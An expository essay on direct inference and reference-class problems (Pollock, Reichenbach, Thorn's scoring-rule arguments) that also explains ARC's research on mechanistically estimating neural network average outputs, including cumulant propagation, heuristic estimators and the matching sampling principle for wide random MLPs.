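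To measure accuracy, Thorn uses proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a person whose probability for a proposition is s expects no other report to score better than s. In symbols, where S(r, 1) is the score for reporting r when the proposition is true and S(r, 0) is the score when it is false, a rule is proper if, for all r and s,

s × S(s, 1) + (1 − s) × S(s, 0) ≥ s × S(r, 1) + (1 − s) × S(r, 0).

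His first theorem is that, under any proper scoring rule, no principled policy has a better total score in any category than using the actual frequency there. If the rule is strictly proper, meaning that only an honest report is best, every other principled policy does worse in at least one category. The proof follows almost directly from the definition of a proper rule. If a share s of a category belongs to the target class and we assign r to every member, the average score is the right-hand side of the inequality. Choosing r = s gives the left-hand side, which is at least as high.

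In the driver example, using separate rates for owners and non-owners improves the forecasts only slightly. The 90% of drivers who own their cars have an accident rate of .06, and the rest have a rate of .16. We score each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, where 1 means an accident and 0 means none, so lower totals are better. For 100,000 drivers, assigning .07 to everyone gives a total penalty of 6,510, and using the separate rates reduces it to 6,420. The improvement is small because most drivers are owners and their rate is close to the average.

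Thorn points out that the theorem applies to each category separately, in reply to the objection that another policy could do better for people who matter more to the insurer. If the insurer can recognize those people, the categories already reflect the difference, and using the frequencies is at least as good for them too. A second theorem covers cases in which we cannot place someone in the finest category. If we know that Tom is a driver but not whether he owns his car, the best principled policy is to use the rate for all drivers.

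Both theorems assume that we know the exact frequencies, but we don't know the accident rate for drivers whose girlfriend is named Martha. For such cases, Thorn uses expected frequencies and shows that using those for the narrowest class maximizes expected accuracy. To find the expected frequency, he treats the narrower class as a member of a class of subsets and uses direct inference to assign a probability to each possible rate. For example, the 500 drivers form one of the 500-member subsets of all 100,000 drivers. If 7,000 of the 100,000 have accidents, the average rate over these subsets is exactly .07, so the expected rate for the 500 is also .07.

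This is close to Pollock's argument, since both apply a form of direct inference to a class of subsets. Thorn needs only the average rate, so the subsets do not have to be large. His accuracy theorems explain why we should match a frequency we know. When we do not know it, he relies on direct inference to estimate it, and the theorems do not show that the estimate will be near the truth.

### What each account takes as basic

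If we know that Tom is a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland and that his girlfriend is named Martha, all of these accounts except Levi's give .07 as the probability that he will have an accident. Levi's gives that value only if we know more about how Tom was selected.

| Account | What it takes as basic | What it derives |
|---|---|---|
| Pollock | The statistical syllogism and proportions among possible things | Default rates for narrower classes, and from these the probabilities for individuals |
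| Reichenbach | Frequencies, and the rule to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics | Probabilities for individuals |
| Kyburg | Known frequency intervals, and rules for choosing between classes | Probabilities for individuals, which may be intervals |
| Levi | Chances of kinds of trial, and knowledge of which kind took place | Degrees of belief about the outcome of a trial |
| Random worlds | Equal weight for every world that fits what we know | Direct inference, the preference for specific classes, and the neglect of irrelevant facts |
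| Maximum entropy | The rule to add no information beyond the known facts | Independence by default, and so the same rate in the narrower class |
| Thorn | Proper scoring rules, equal treatment of people we cannot tell apart, and direct inference where frequencies are unknown | The preference for narrower classes |

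## Typical-case averages in estimates of neural network behavior

Researchers who want to know how a neural network behaves on average face a problem like the insurer's. They can compute some averages easily, but the one they need does not follow from those, so they use a default estimate.

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its fixed weights, adds the results, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The task is to estimate the network's average output, given its weights and a probability distribution over inputs.

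The usual way to estimate a network's average output is Monte Carlo sampling, running the network on N random inputs and averaging the outputs. The estimate's mean squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, is looking for methods that compute the average from the weights without running the network.

ARC wants such estimates mainly for events too rare to sample. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical program that labels each output of an AI system 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not, so the average label is the probability of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10<sup>−18</sup>, and sampling would need about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to detect it. About 3 million runs are enough to estimate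 the three probabilities roughly, and multiplying them gives an estimate for the catastrophe. In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's executive director describes the wider aim as finding explanations of network behavior and using them to detect and address misalignment, meaning behavior or goals the developers did not intend.

### The presumption of independence

If nobody has shown that the three conditions are independent, multiplying their probabilities relies on an assumption that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) examine in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. When we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y relate, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

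E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y],

where E means the average. If X and Y are each 1 when some event happens and 0 when it does not, this is the default independence that Pollock showed to be equivalent to nonclassical direct inference.

We can also read the estimate as an average over a collection of cases. Suppose X takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs, and so does Y, but we do not know which value of Y goes with which value of X. The average product is 4.67 if the two lists run in the same order and 3.33 if they run in opposite orders. Averaged over all six possible pairings, it is 4, the product of the two means. The two are equal for lists of any length, because each value of X is paired with each value of Y equally often. Anyone who uses the estimate for a particular X and Y is treating their actual pairing as typical of the possible pairings.

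Christiano and colleagues take their main example from number theory. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives a probability of roughly 1/(ln N)² that both are true. The estimated number of pairs up to N is then N/(ln N)², which grows without limit as N grows.

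That estimate needs correcting because x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. All primes except 2 are odd, so both events require x to be odd, which has probability 1/2. Pollock's overlap rule divides the estimate by this probability, doubling it. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Only one of any three consecutive values of x makes both x and x + 2 indivisible by 3, a share of 1/3, whereas independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. After similar corrections for all larger primes, the estimate is about 1.32 times the original.

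The first estimate could also have been completely wrong. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes with probability 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two sources of uncertainty. The calculated probability allows for unusually many or few twin primes by chance, but not for a connection between the events that we may have missed.

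They estimate that they could find convincing arguments of this kind for more than 75% of the unsolved problems in number theory listed on Wikipedia. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they judged the arguments themselves and have no formal test for spurious ones.

### Heuristic estimators

To make such reasoning precise, Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator, an efficient program G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments π<sub>1</sub>, …, π<sub>n</sub> and returns a best guess at the value of Y, written G(Y | π<sub>1</sub>, …, π<sub>n</sub>). They model it on a proof verifier, a program that checks whether a proof is valid. Like a verifier, the estimator does not have to find the arguments. But it gives a number even without any arguments and revises it as they arrive, whereas a verifier gives no verdict until it receives a valid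 proof.

ARC illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Before anyone calculates a root, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the best guess for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, and an estimator given an argument for this should raise its guess to 90.5. The sixth decimal digit of √102 is 4, which should bring the guess back to 90. Given all twenty digits, the estimator should return the exact sum.

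Christiano and colleagues propose logic circuits as a simple place to test estimators. A circuit consists of gates that combine zeros and ones, and the task is to estimate how often its output is 1 for random inputs. The simplest method assumes that every gate's two inputs are independent. In one of their examples, the last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The method estimates that each input is 1 with probability 3/8, so it gives the output a probability of 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64 of being 1. The correct probability is 2/8, because the two inputs share a common source and are usually equal. A better estimate has to account for such correlations.

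### Cumulants

For more than two quantities, the standard measures of correlation are cumulants, written κ. The cumulant of a single quantity is its mean, and the cumulant of two quantities is their covariance. The cumulant of three is the part of their average product that means and covariances leave unexplained:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − E[X]κ(Y, Z) − E[Y]κ(X, Z) − E[Z]κ(X, Y).

To get the average product of k quantities, one lists every way of dividing them into groups, multiplies the cumulants of the groups in each division, and adds up the results. One of these divisions puts all k quantities in a single group, so the formula also gives the cumulant of order k once we know the average product and the lower-order cumulants.

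The joint cumulant of several quantities is 0 if some of them are independent of all the rest, so setting an unknown cumulant to 0 extends the presumption of independence to three or more quantities. Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates each layer's cumulants up to some chosen order from those of the layer before, and treats higher-order cumulants as 0. Stopping at order 2 amounts to treating every layer as Gaussian (normal), because all higher cumulants of a joint Gaussian distribution are 0.

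### A network with two inputs

Suppose that a network has two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, which are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. It has two hidden units,

h<sub>1</sub> = relu(x<sub>1</sub>) and h<sub>2</sub> = relu((x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)/√2),

and its output is relu(h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>). We want the average output.

The scaled sum (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)/√2 has variance 1, so both hidden units apply relu to a standard Gaussian. Each unit's output has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, mean square 1/2, and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The difference d = h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub> therefore has mean 0. If d were Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average of relu(d) would be σ/√(2π), or about 0.399σ.

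If we presume that h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> are independent, the variance of d is 0.341 + 0.341 ≈ 0.682. Then σ ≈ 0.826, and the estimate is about 0.33.

But both units depend on x<sub>1</sub>. The numbers that enter them have a correlation of 1/√2, which is the cosine of θ = 45°, or π/4. For two standard Gaussians with correlation cos θ, a known formula gives

E[h<sub>1</sub>h<sub>2</sub>] = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π) ≈ 0.378.

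Subtracting the product of the means, 0.159, leaves a covariance of about 0.219. The variance of d is now 0.682 − 2 × 0.219 ≈ 0.245, so σ ≈ 0.495 and the estimate is about 0.20.

We can also find the true average, by writing the inputs in polar coordinates as x<sub>1</sub> = R cos φ and x<sub>2</sub> = R sin φ. All directions φ are equally likely, and R averages √(π/2) ≈ 1.253. The output depends on the direction as follows:

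- Between −90° and −45°, h<sub>2</sub> is 0 and the output is R cos φ.
- Between −45° and 22.5°, the output is R(cos φ − cos(φ − 45°)).
- In all other directions, the output is 0.

Integrating over these directions without the factor R gives 2 sin 22.5° ≈ 0.765. Dividing by the full circle, 2π, and multiplying by the average R gives 0.153.

| What the estimate takes into account | Average output |
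|---|---|
| Means and variances of h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> | 0.329 |
| Their covariance as well | 0.197 |
| The fourth cumulant of d as well | 0.178 |
| True value | 0.153 |

The estimate of 0.197 is still too high because d is not Gaussian. For 3/8 of all directions both hidden units are 0, so d is exactly 0. The remaining values must be more spread out to produce the same variance, and a distribution like that has a smaller average positive part than a Gaussian. The fourth cumulant of d measures this departure. It is E[d⁴] − 3σ⁴ ≈ 0.138, and the corresponding correction, κ<sub>4</sub>/(24σ³√(2π)), lowers the estimate by 0.019. (The third cumulant is 0 because d is as likely to take any value as its negative.)

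The first estimate has two errors. If h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> were independent, the average output would be 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282, so the Gaussian approximation accounts for the rise from 0.282 to 0.329. Most of the error comes from presuming independence.

### The matching sampling principle

It is hard to say how accurate an estimator must be to count as good. In 2025, ARC adopted random sampling as the standard to meet. ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, for every kind of network, some estimator can do at least as well as sampling in comparable time if given a suitable explanation of the network.

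The statement involves a network M with parameters θ and two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. The estimator G receives θ, an explanation π that is no longer than θ up to a constant factor, the context c, and a tolerance ε. It may run for about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network. Its error must satisfy

E<sub>c</sub>[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E<sub>c</sub>[Var<sub>x</sub>(M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x))].

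The right-hand side is the mean squared error of sampling with 1/ε² inputs. G estimates the average over x, and the average over c measures how accurate its estimates are. Large errors in a few contexts are therefore acceptable if the errors elsewhere are small enough.

ARC added the context to close a loophole in its first version, where the explanation could simply contain the answer. An explanation of limited length cannot contain the answers for every context, so it has to describe something about the network that helps across contexts. ARC does not ask for accuracy on every context, because a context could encode an arbitrary computer program, and no explanation written before anyone chose the program could be expected to cover it.

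In a second version, a training algorithm T turns a random seed s into the parameters, and an explaining algorithm E produces the explanation from the same seed in comparable time. The squared error is then averaged over s as well as c, and so over the networks that this training process could have produced.

ARC also requires G to be mechanistic, which it loosely defines as deducing the estimate from the network's structure. Suppose G has a crude argument for estimating that a network with 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs has an average output of 0, and then runs the network on 100 of those inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would return 1. ARC wants G to return 100/2<sup>n</sup>, because nothing in the argument connects those 100 inputs with the rest. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique, quotes ARC researcher Michael Winer's similar rule of never assuming that unseen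 behavior resembles seen behavior.

ARC believes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling everywhere would greatly outperform sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. But ARC does not expect a large advantage in every case. Suppose the output depends only on the first 10 bits of the input and is a random 0 or 1 for each of their 1,024 combinations. With time for 512 runs, G can check 512 different combinations and guess 1/2 for the others. Its mean squared error is about 0.00012, against about 0.00049 for sampling.

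*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies the principle to several random problems that don't involve neural networks. One problem is to estimate the probability that a random vector x has a non-negative dot product with each of k given vectors. For any x, each of k randomly chosen vectors meets the condition half the time, so the average probability over all choices of the k vectors is exactly 2<sup>−k</sup>. When k = 2, the average is 1/4, but the probability for two vectors 45° apart is 3/8. To compete with sampling, an estimator has to use the specific vectors it is given to improve on the average.

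### Wide random networks

The most developed result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, with n inputs, n outputs, and L hidden layers of n units each. Each weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard way to set the weights before training. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians.

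The network is random, but the estimator is given its actual weights. Averaging the output over all possible weights would give 0, since each weight in the last layer is as likely to be positive as negative. In a wide network with one hidden layer, the average output for the actual weights is typically about 0.8 away from 0. Wu and colleagues estimate the average for the actual weights, which are the context in the matching sampling principle, and then average the squared error over random networks.

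Their algorithm tracks cumulants up to a maximum order K:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the input, which has means of 0, variances of 1, and no other non-zero cumulants.
2. At each multiplication by weights, it updates the cumulants exactly. A matrix W turns a mean vector μ into Wμ and a covariance matrix Σ into WΣW<sup>T</sup>, with similar rules for higher orders.
3. At each activation function, it estimates the new cumulants by expanding the function in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables, and keeping only some of the terms.
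4. At the last layer, it returns the estimated means.

For Gaussian inputs Z<sub>i</sub> and Z<sub>j</sub> to two units with activation function f, the covariance after the activation function is

Cov(f(Z<sub>i</sub>), f(Z<sub>j</sub>)) = Σ<sub>k≥1</sub> a<sub>k</sub>b<sub>k</sub> Cov(Z<sub>i</sub>, Z<sub>j</sub>)<sup>k</sup>/k!,

where a<sub>k</sub> and b<sub>k</sub> are the Hermite coefficients of f for the two inputs. In the network with two inputs, the first term is 0.177 and the second adds 0.040, which already comes close to the exact 0.219. With K = 2, the algorithm keeps only the first term, and its estimate for that network would be 0.23 instead of 0.20. The loss is small in wide networks, because the covariance between two different units is typically of order 1/√n, and its higher powers are smaller still.

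This shortcut fails for a unit's own variance, which does not shrink with n. For one ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian input, the first term gives a variance of 0.25, but the true value is 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore also expand powers of the activation function, which gives exact variances when K = 2. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarizes the cumulants of order K + 1. In a test without these two changes, the error stopped falling as the networks became wider.

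#### The theorem and the measurements

With both changes, the mean squared error is of order 1/n<sup>K</sup>, which can be lower than the error from sampling with the same amount of computation. When K = 2, multiplying the covariance matrices takes about n³ operations, as does running the network on n inputs. Covariance propagation then has an error of order 1/n², compared with 1/n for sampling.

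Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks of fixed depth as the width n grows. The basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time O(n²/ε²), the same as sampling. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², a version that stores the higher cumulants in compressed form takes only O(n/ε²), which is faster by a factor of n. The proofs cover polynomial activation functions, which do not include relu. Wu and colleagues expect the results to extend to other functions, but the evidence for relu is experimental.

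They tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers, using K from 1 to 4. For each setting, they averaged the squared error over all outputs of five random networks, estimating the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the compressed versions had errors about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With 4 hidden layers, their errors were 10 to 100 times smaller. With 8, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. At small widths the algorithms did poorly, and raising K sometimes increased the error.

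The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average is a probability. If this probability is below 1/N, sampling with N inputs is less accurate than always guessing 0. The algorithm with K = 3 took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, or about 2 in a million.

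They also used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on sampled inputs. The comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimize them for hardware.

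#### Depth, narrow networks and training

Cumulant propagation, unlike sampling, is less accurate for deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)<sup>K</sup>, and their measurements roughly agree. If the conjecture is right, making a network four times deeper could multiply the error by 64 when K = 3. ARC has since set up a public contest to find better algorithms. In June, AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that the contest's target networks, which have width 256, would go from 8 layers to 32.

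It is also unknown whether any such method can match sampling for a narrow network as ε goes to 0. Trained networks are a further problem because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm drops those by default. ARC hopes that an explanation built up during training could be used to identify which ones to track.

### Properties that no known estimator has

Before ARC used sampling as its standard, it tried to specify a good estimator by listing the coherence properties it should have. Christiano and colleagues proposed six in 2022:

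- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Given a proof that X is at least 0, the estimator can be led to an estimate that stays at or above 0 whatever other arguments it receives.
- Irrelevant arguments leave the estimate unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering arguments leaves it unchanged.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

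They knew of no estimator with all six. Cumulant propagation, for example, can violate the requirement about proofs. Suppose that a die roll is 1 or 2, 3 or 4, or 5 or 6. These three events each have probability 1/3, and any two of them have a covariance of −1/9. If we set their third cumulant to 0, the estimated probability that all three happen on one roll is

1/27 − 3 × (1/3 × 1/9) = −2/27.

The true probability is 0, and no probability can be negative.

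Christiano and colleagues deliberately left out the attractive property that an extra argument never makes an estimate worse. Suppose that A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and that we estimate their sum at 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1, which is closer to the true sum in three of the four possible cases for B and C. If B and C are both −1, however, the sum is −1, and the valid proof makes the estimate worse.

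*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version of it, called iterated estimation, applies when Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, an estimator that has seen only the digit of √101 estimates 90.5, and it should expect its estimate after seeing the next digit to be 90.5 on average. A stronger version of this requirement, error orthogonality, is that the error in one estimate also appears unrelated to other estimates the program could already make.

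These conditions relate the program's estimates only to each other, so a program that always returned 0 would satisfy both, although it would fail the requirement about constants. The 2024 paper therefore considered accuracy, which compares estimates with true values. In its simplest form, accuracy means that the errors average 0 over some distribution of expressions. The paper tested this on the average product of jointly Gaussian variables and on the permanent of a matrix, which is computed like the determinant but without minus signs. In both cases, accuracy proved hard to achieve even with a few simple arguments. ARC rejected accuracy as the right formal version of the requirement and left open what the right version is.

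The matching sampling principle sets a different kind of goal, since researchers can check it by measuring errors, without first agreeing on how an ideal estimator would reason. In a later comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a member of ARC explains that the organization has also changed its definition of an estimator, from a single G(X | π) to a family G<sub>m</sub>(X | π), where m is the amount of computation allowed.

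## Does counting every subset equally assume what it should prove?

More than 99% of the groups of 500 that can be formed from the 100,000 Maryland drivers have an accident rate between 4% and 10%. This figure weights every group equally, but one could instead weight every possible rate equally. A group of 500 can contain from 0 to 500 drivers with accidents, so it has 501 possible rates, and only 31 of these lie between 4% and 10%. Weighting the rates equally would put about 6% of the weight on that range, and the expected rate would be 50%. So the principle of agreement supports an expectation about the drivers whose girlfriend is named Martha only if it is right to weight the groups equally.

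The principle of indifference, or of insufficient reason, is the idea that we should give equal weight to cases when we have no reason to favor any of them. Its best-known problem is that different ways of dividing up the cases give different answers. In *Probabilities for AI*, Pollock himself calls nonclassical direct inference a kind of "principle of insufficient reason."

An advantage of giving equal weight to rates is that it lets us learn from a sample. Suppose an insurer checks 100 of the 500 drivers and finds that 20 of them had accidents. The expected rate for the other 400 becomes about 21% if rates get equal weight, but stays at 7% if groups do. The random-worlds method fails to learn from samples in the same way. Pollock leaves such learning to his theory of statistical induction, which would override the default here.

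Carnap's logical probability had a similar difficulty. In the conclusion of the shorter *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock writes that the problem of finding the right probability measure for such a theory proved insurmountable. He says that his own inferences come from theorems and do not need "ad hoc postulates." The objection is that giving every subset equal weight is itself such a postulate.

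### Pollock's replies

Pollock reports two versions of the objection in the 2007 manuscript. One is that his theorems contain a hidden assumption about uniform distributions, which give every case the same probability. He answers that he has given the proof, and asks where the gap is. He thinks it makes no sense to speak of uniform distributions for proportions or indefinite probabilities. He suspects that his critics are thinking of random variables, which he describes as functions that assign values to the members of a population. An indefinite probability such as .07 is a single number, so it has no distribution of values as a random variable does.

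In the other version, critics say that the crossproduct principle, by which proportions multiply when one forms pairs, assumes independence. Pollock replies that they are confusing proportions with probabilities. In finite sets, a proportion is a ratio of two counts, and the principle holds because the number of pairs in A × B is the number of As times the number of Bs. He accepts that we cannot count the members of infinite sets this way, but says "the algebra is the same."

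### Finite sets

For finite sets, Pollock is right that the proof has no gap. We can check the theorem by counting, without supposing that anyone picks a subset at random.

Talk of uniform distributions may still make sense here. In a finite set, the proportion of members with some feature equals the probability of that feature under a uniform distribution. The share of As is also a function that assigns a value to each subset in a population of subsets. This fits Pollock's own description of a random variable, and the principle of agreement describes how its values are distributed. Pollock also moves freely between the language of counting and the language of probability. In his proof, he calls the arrangement that can occur in the most ways the "most probable" one.

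Counting every subset equally matters only when someone uses the count to form an expectation about a particular class. Pollock makes this step with the statistical syllogism, which he also uses for ordinary frequencies. If we expect Tom to avoid an accident because 93% of drivers like him do, we also count each driver equally. So a critic who accepts the inference about Tom has to explain why it is wrong to count subsets the same way. The best answer is probably that subsets can be counted by membership or by rate, with very different results. Pollock does not discuss this alternative.

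### Infinite sets

Pollock's default rule concerns infinite sets of possible things, where the number of members does not determine a proportion. For example, there are as many real numbers between 0 and 0.1 as between 0 and 1. The whole numbers in their usual order are half even, but if we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, each number still appears exactly once and only about a third of any long initial stretch is even.

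The same is true of classes. In an endless list of drivers with an accident rate of .07, there are exactly as many classes with a rate of .5 as classes with a rate of .07. Given one class with a long-run rate of .5, adding or removing any of the drivers in places 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on does not change its rate, and there are as many ways of doing this as there are classes of drivers in the whole list. The same holds for a class with a rate of .07. So if nearly all classes agree with the overall rate, this must be because of the proportion function, which Pollock postulates.

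Pollock's repaired argument for infinite sets does assume equal weights, though he openly states the principles that introduce them. The argument splits each class C into a part inside some finite set B* and a part outside it. If B* contains one possible driver, it has two subsets, one with the driver and one without, and counting gives each a proportion of 1/2. By the crossproduct principle, the driver then belongs to exactly half of all classes C. If B* contains two drivers, each of its four subsets has a proportion of 1/4, as if a separate fair coin toss decided whether each driver is in C. A function that put each driver in a fifth of the classes would also satisfy the standard axioms, but it would conflict with Pollock's assumptions.

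#### The crossproduct principle and independence

If two draws are independent, the probability of getting an A on both is the product of the separate probabilities. The crossproduct principle gives

ρ(A × A, B × B) = ρ(A, B) × ρ(A, B),

which has the same form. To test whether it does the same work, suppose that we drop the principle and adopt a proportion function on which the drivers in a sequence are always alike. In 7% of sequences everyone has an accident, and in the other 93% nobody does. The accident rate in each place is still .07. But every sequence has a rate of either 0 or 1, so none is close to .07 and the law of large numbers fails. In an infinite set, neither the standard axioms nor the rule for counting finite sets excludes such a function. The crossproduct principle excludes it, just as independence excludes perfectly correlated draws in the ordinary law.

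Critics are therefore right about the mathematics, but Pollock is right that he isn't assuming anything about how accidents happen. If two drivers collide, both have an accident, so their accidents are not independent. B × B contains the pair formed by these two drivers, but it also pairs each of them with every other possible driver, including drivers in other possible worlds. The principle describes all these pairs together, so collisions do not affect it.

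The crossproduct principle also doesn't directly assume the default independence that Pollock wants to justify. Default independence is about two properties of the same thing, such as a driver's accidents and his girlfriend's name, while the principle is about the two members of a pair. The principle would hold even if every driver whose girlfriend is named Martha had an accident.

### How much symmetry agreement needs

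The principle of agreement does not require every subset to have equal weight. Pollock considers only equal weights, so the calculations here add to his argument.

Counting each subset of B once gives the same proportions as tossing a fair coin for each member to decide whether it enters C. Suppose the coin is biased, so that each member enters with probability q. If B has n members, a subset with k members now has the weight

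q<sup>k</sup>(1 − q)<sup>n − k</sup>.

A subset's weight depends only on its size k, so subsets of the same size still have equal weight. The elementary proof of agreement treats each size separately and shows that exceptions are rare among subsets of any large size. Shifting weight between sizes therefore doesn't affect the result, as long as small subsets get little weight.

For example, let B be the 100,000 drivers and q be 0.1. The typical group now has about 10,000 members instead of 50,000, but more than 99.9% of the weight still falls on groups with an accident rate between 6% and 8%.

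The indifference result does change. Under equal counting, a typical subset contains half of B, but now it contains a proportion q. Pollock says that .5 would be a reasonable expectation if we were choosing properties "in some random way," but tossing a coin with q = 0.1 is also random. If we gave half of the weight to groups chosen with q = 0.1 and half to groups chosen with q = 0.9, no single size would be typical, but nearly all the groups would still have an accident rate close to 7%.

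C must still be large enough. If q is 10/n, C has about ten members however large B is, and most subsets of that size do not agree with B.

#### When As are more likely to enter

The result changes if being A affects the chance of entering C. Let 30% of B be A, and suppose that As enter with probability 0.8 and the other members with probability 0.4. On average, C then contains As that make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of B, and other members that make up 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 of B. The share of As in C is about

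0.24/(0.24 + 0.28) ≈ 0.46.

The odds of being A are 3/7 in B. Members of B that are A are twice as likely to enter C as those that are not, so the odds in C are 6/7.

These shares cluster as tightly as before, but around a different number. If B has 1,000 members, their standard deviation is about 0.014, as it was for 500-member subsets under equal counting. Subsets whose share of As is within 0.05 of 0.3 still make up more than 99.9% of all subsets, but they now have less than a trillionth of the total weight.

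| Probability of entering C | Typical size of C, as a share of B | Typical share of As in C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every member | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 for every member | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 for every member or 0.9 for every member, with equal weight | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 for As, 0.4 for others | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 for As, 0.8 for others | 0.68 | 0.18 |

In the first three rows, selection into C is unrelated to being A. Swapping an A in C for a non-A outside C does not change the subset's weight. Together with large size, this symmetry is enough for agreement.

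Giving each member of B the same chance of entering C would not be enough. Suppose that half of the weight goes to subsets drawn only from the As and half to subsets drawn only from the other members, with a fair coin toss deciding whether each eligible member enters. Every member of B then enters C with probability 1/4, but nearly all the weight is on subsets whose share of As is 1 or 0.

#### Whether the symmetry is already the conclusion

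The assumption may seem to restate the conclusion. If the As and the other members of B fall in a particular C at the same rate, it follows by arithmetic that C has the same share of As as B. Assuming equal rates for the drivers whose girlfriend is named Martha would therefore take for granted the point in question.

The argument is not circular, because the symmetry assumption is about the weights of all the possible classes and doesn't guarantee equal rates of entry into any one of them. For example, it holds for ten-member subsets, most of which do not agree with B. The theorem takes us from symmetric weights to nearly equal rates of entry in nearly all large classes.

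The assumption is still a strong one. Suppose an insurer suspects that some unstudied characteristic of drivers is connected with accidents, but doesn't know in which direction. He might give half of the weight to classes that As are twice as likely to enter and half to classes that they are half as likely to enter. If 30% of the drivers were A, the share of As in C would almost certainly be close to either 0.46 or 0.18. Counting all large subsets equally gives almost no weight to either possibility. It makes it nearly certain that C has no substantial connection with A, even though it may seem neutral on that question.

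Pollock could reply that his rule applies only when we know of nothing that overrides it, and that the mere possibility of a connection is not a reason to expect one. That is a reasonable default, but it is a judgment about which possibilities to take seriously, and the theorem does not support it.

### Random networks with a different distribution of weights

Results about random neural networks also depend on the choice of probability distribution. Wu and colleagues draw the weights from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the width. Software draws a new network's starting weights the same way, but no comparable procedure generates the classes that people ask about in direct inference. We can still ask which conclusions would hold under a different distribution, as we did for subsets. The examples below are not from Wu and colleagues.

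Some steps of their algorithm do not depend on the distribution. For example, the covariance update at each multiplication by weights is exact for any weights.

Other conclusions depend only on some features of the distribution. For example, keeping only the first term for the covariance between two units requires their inputs to have a covariance of order 1/√n. Suppose that each weight is instead √(2/n) or −√(2/n), decided by a fair coin toss. For two units in the first layer, the covariance of their inputs is the sum of n products, each equal to 2/n or −2/n. The typical size of this sum is 2/√n, the same as with Gaussian weights. Switching to coin-toss weights thus resembles changing q from 0.5 to 0.1, which left agreement intact. This calculation covers only the first layer, so it does not prove that the full error bound, which concerns every layer, carries over.

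The result changes under a third distribution, in which the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 1/√n and variance 1/n. The average squared weight is still 2/n, so the input to each first-layer unit still has a variance of about 2. But the inputs to two different units now have a covariance of about 1, and so a correlation of about 1/2, however wide the network is. In nearly all wide networks of this kind the correlation is close to 1/2, so it still concentrates, but not around 0. This corresponds to letting As enter C more often than non-As. Keeping only the first term for a pair of ReLU units now misses about 14% of their covariance, and widening the network does not reduce this error.

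## Right on average and right in nearly every case

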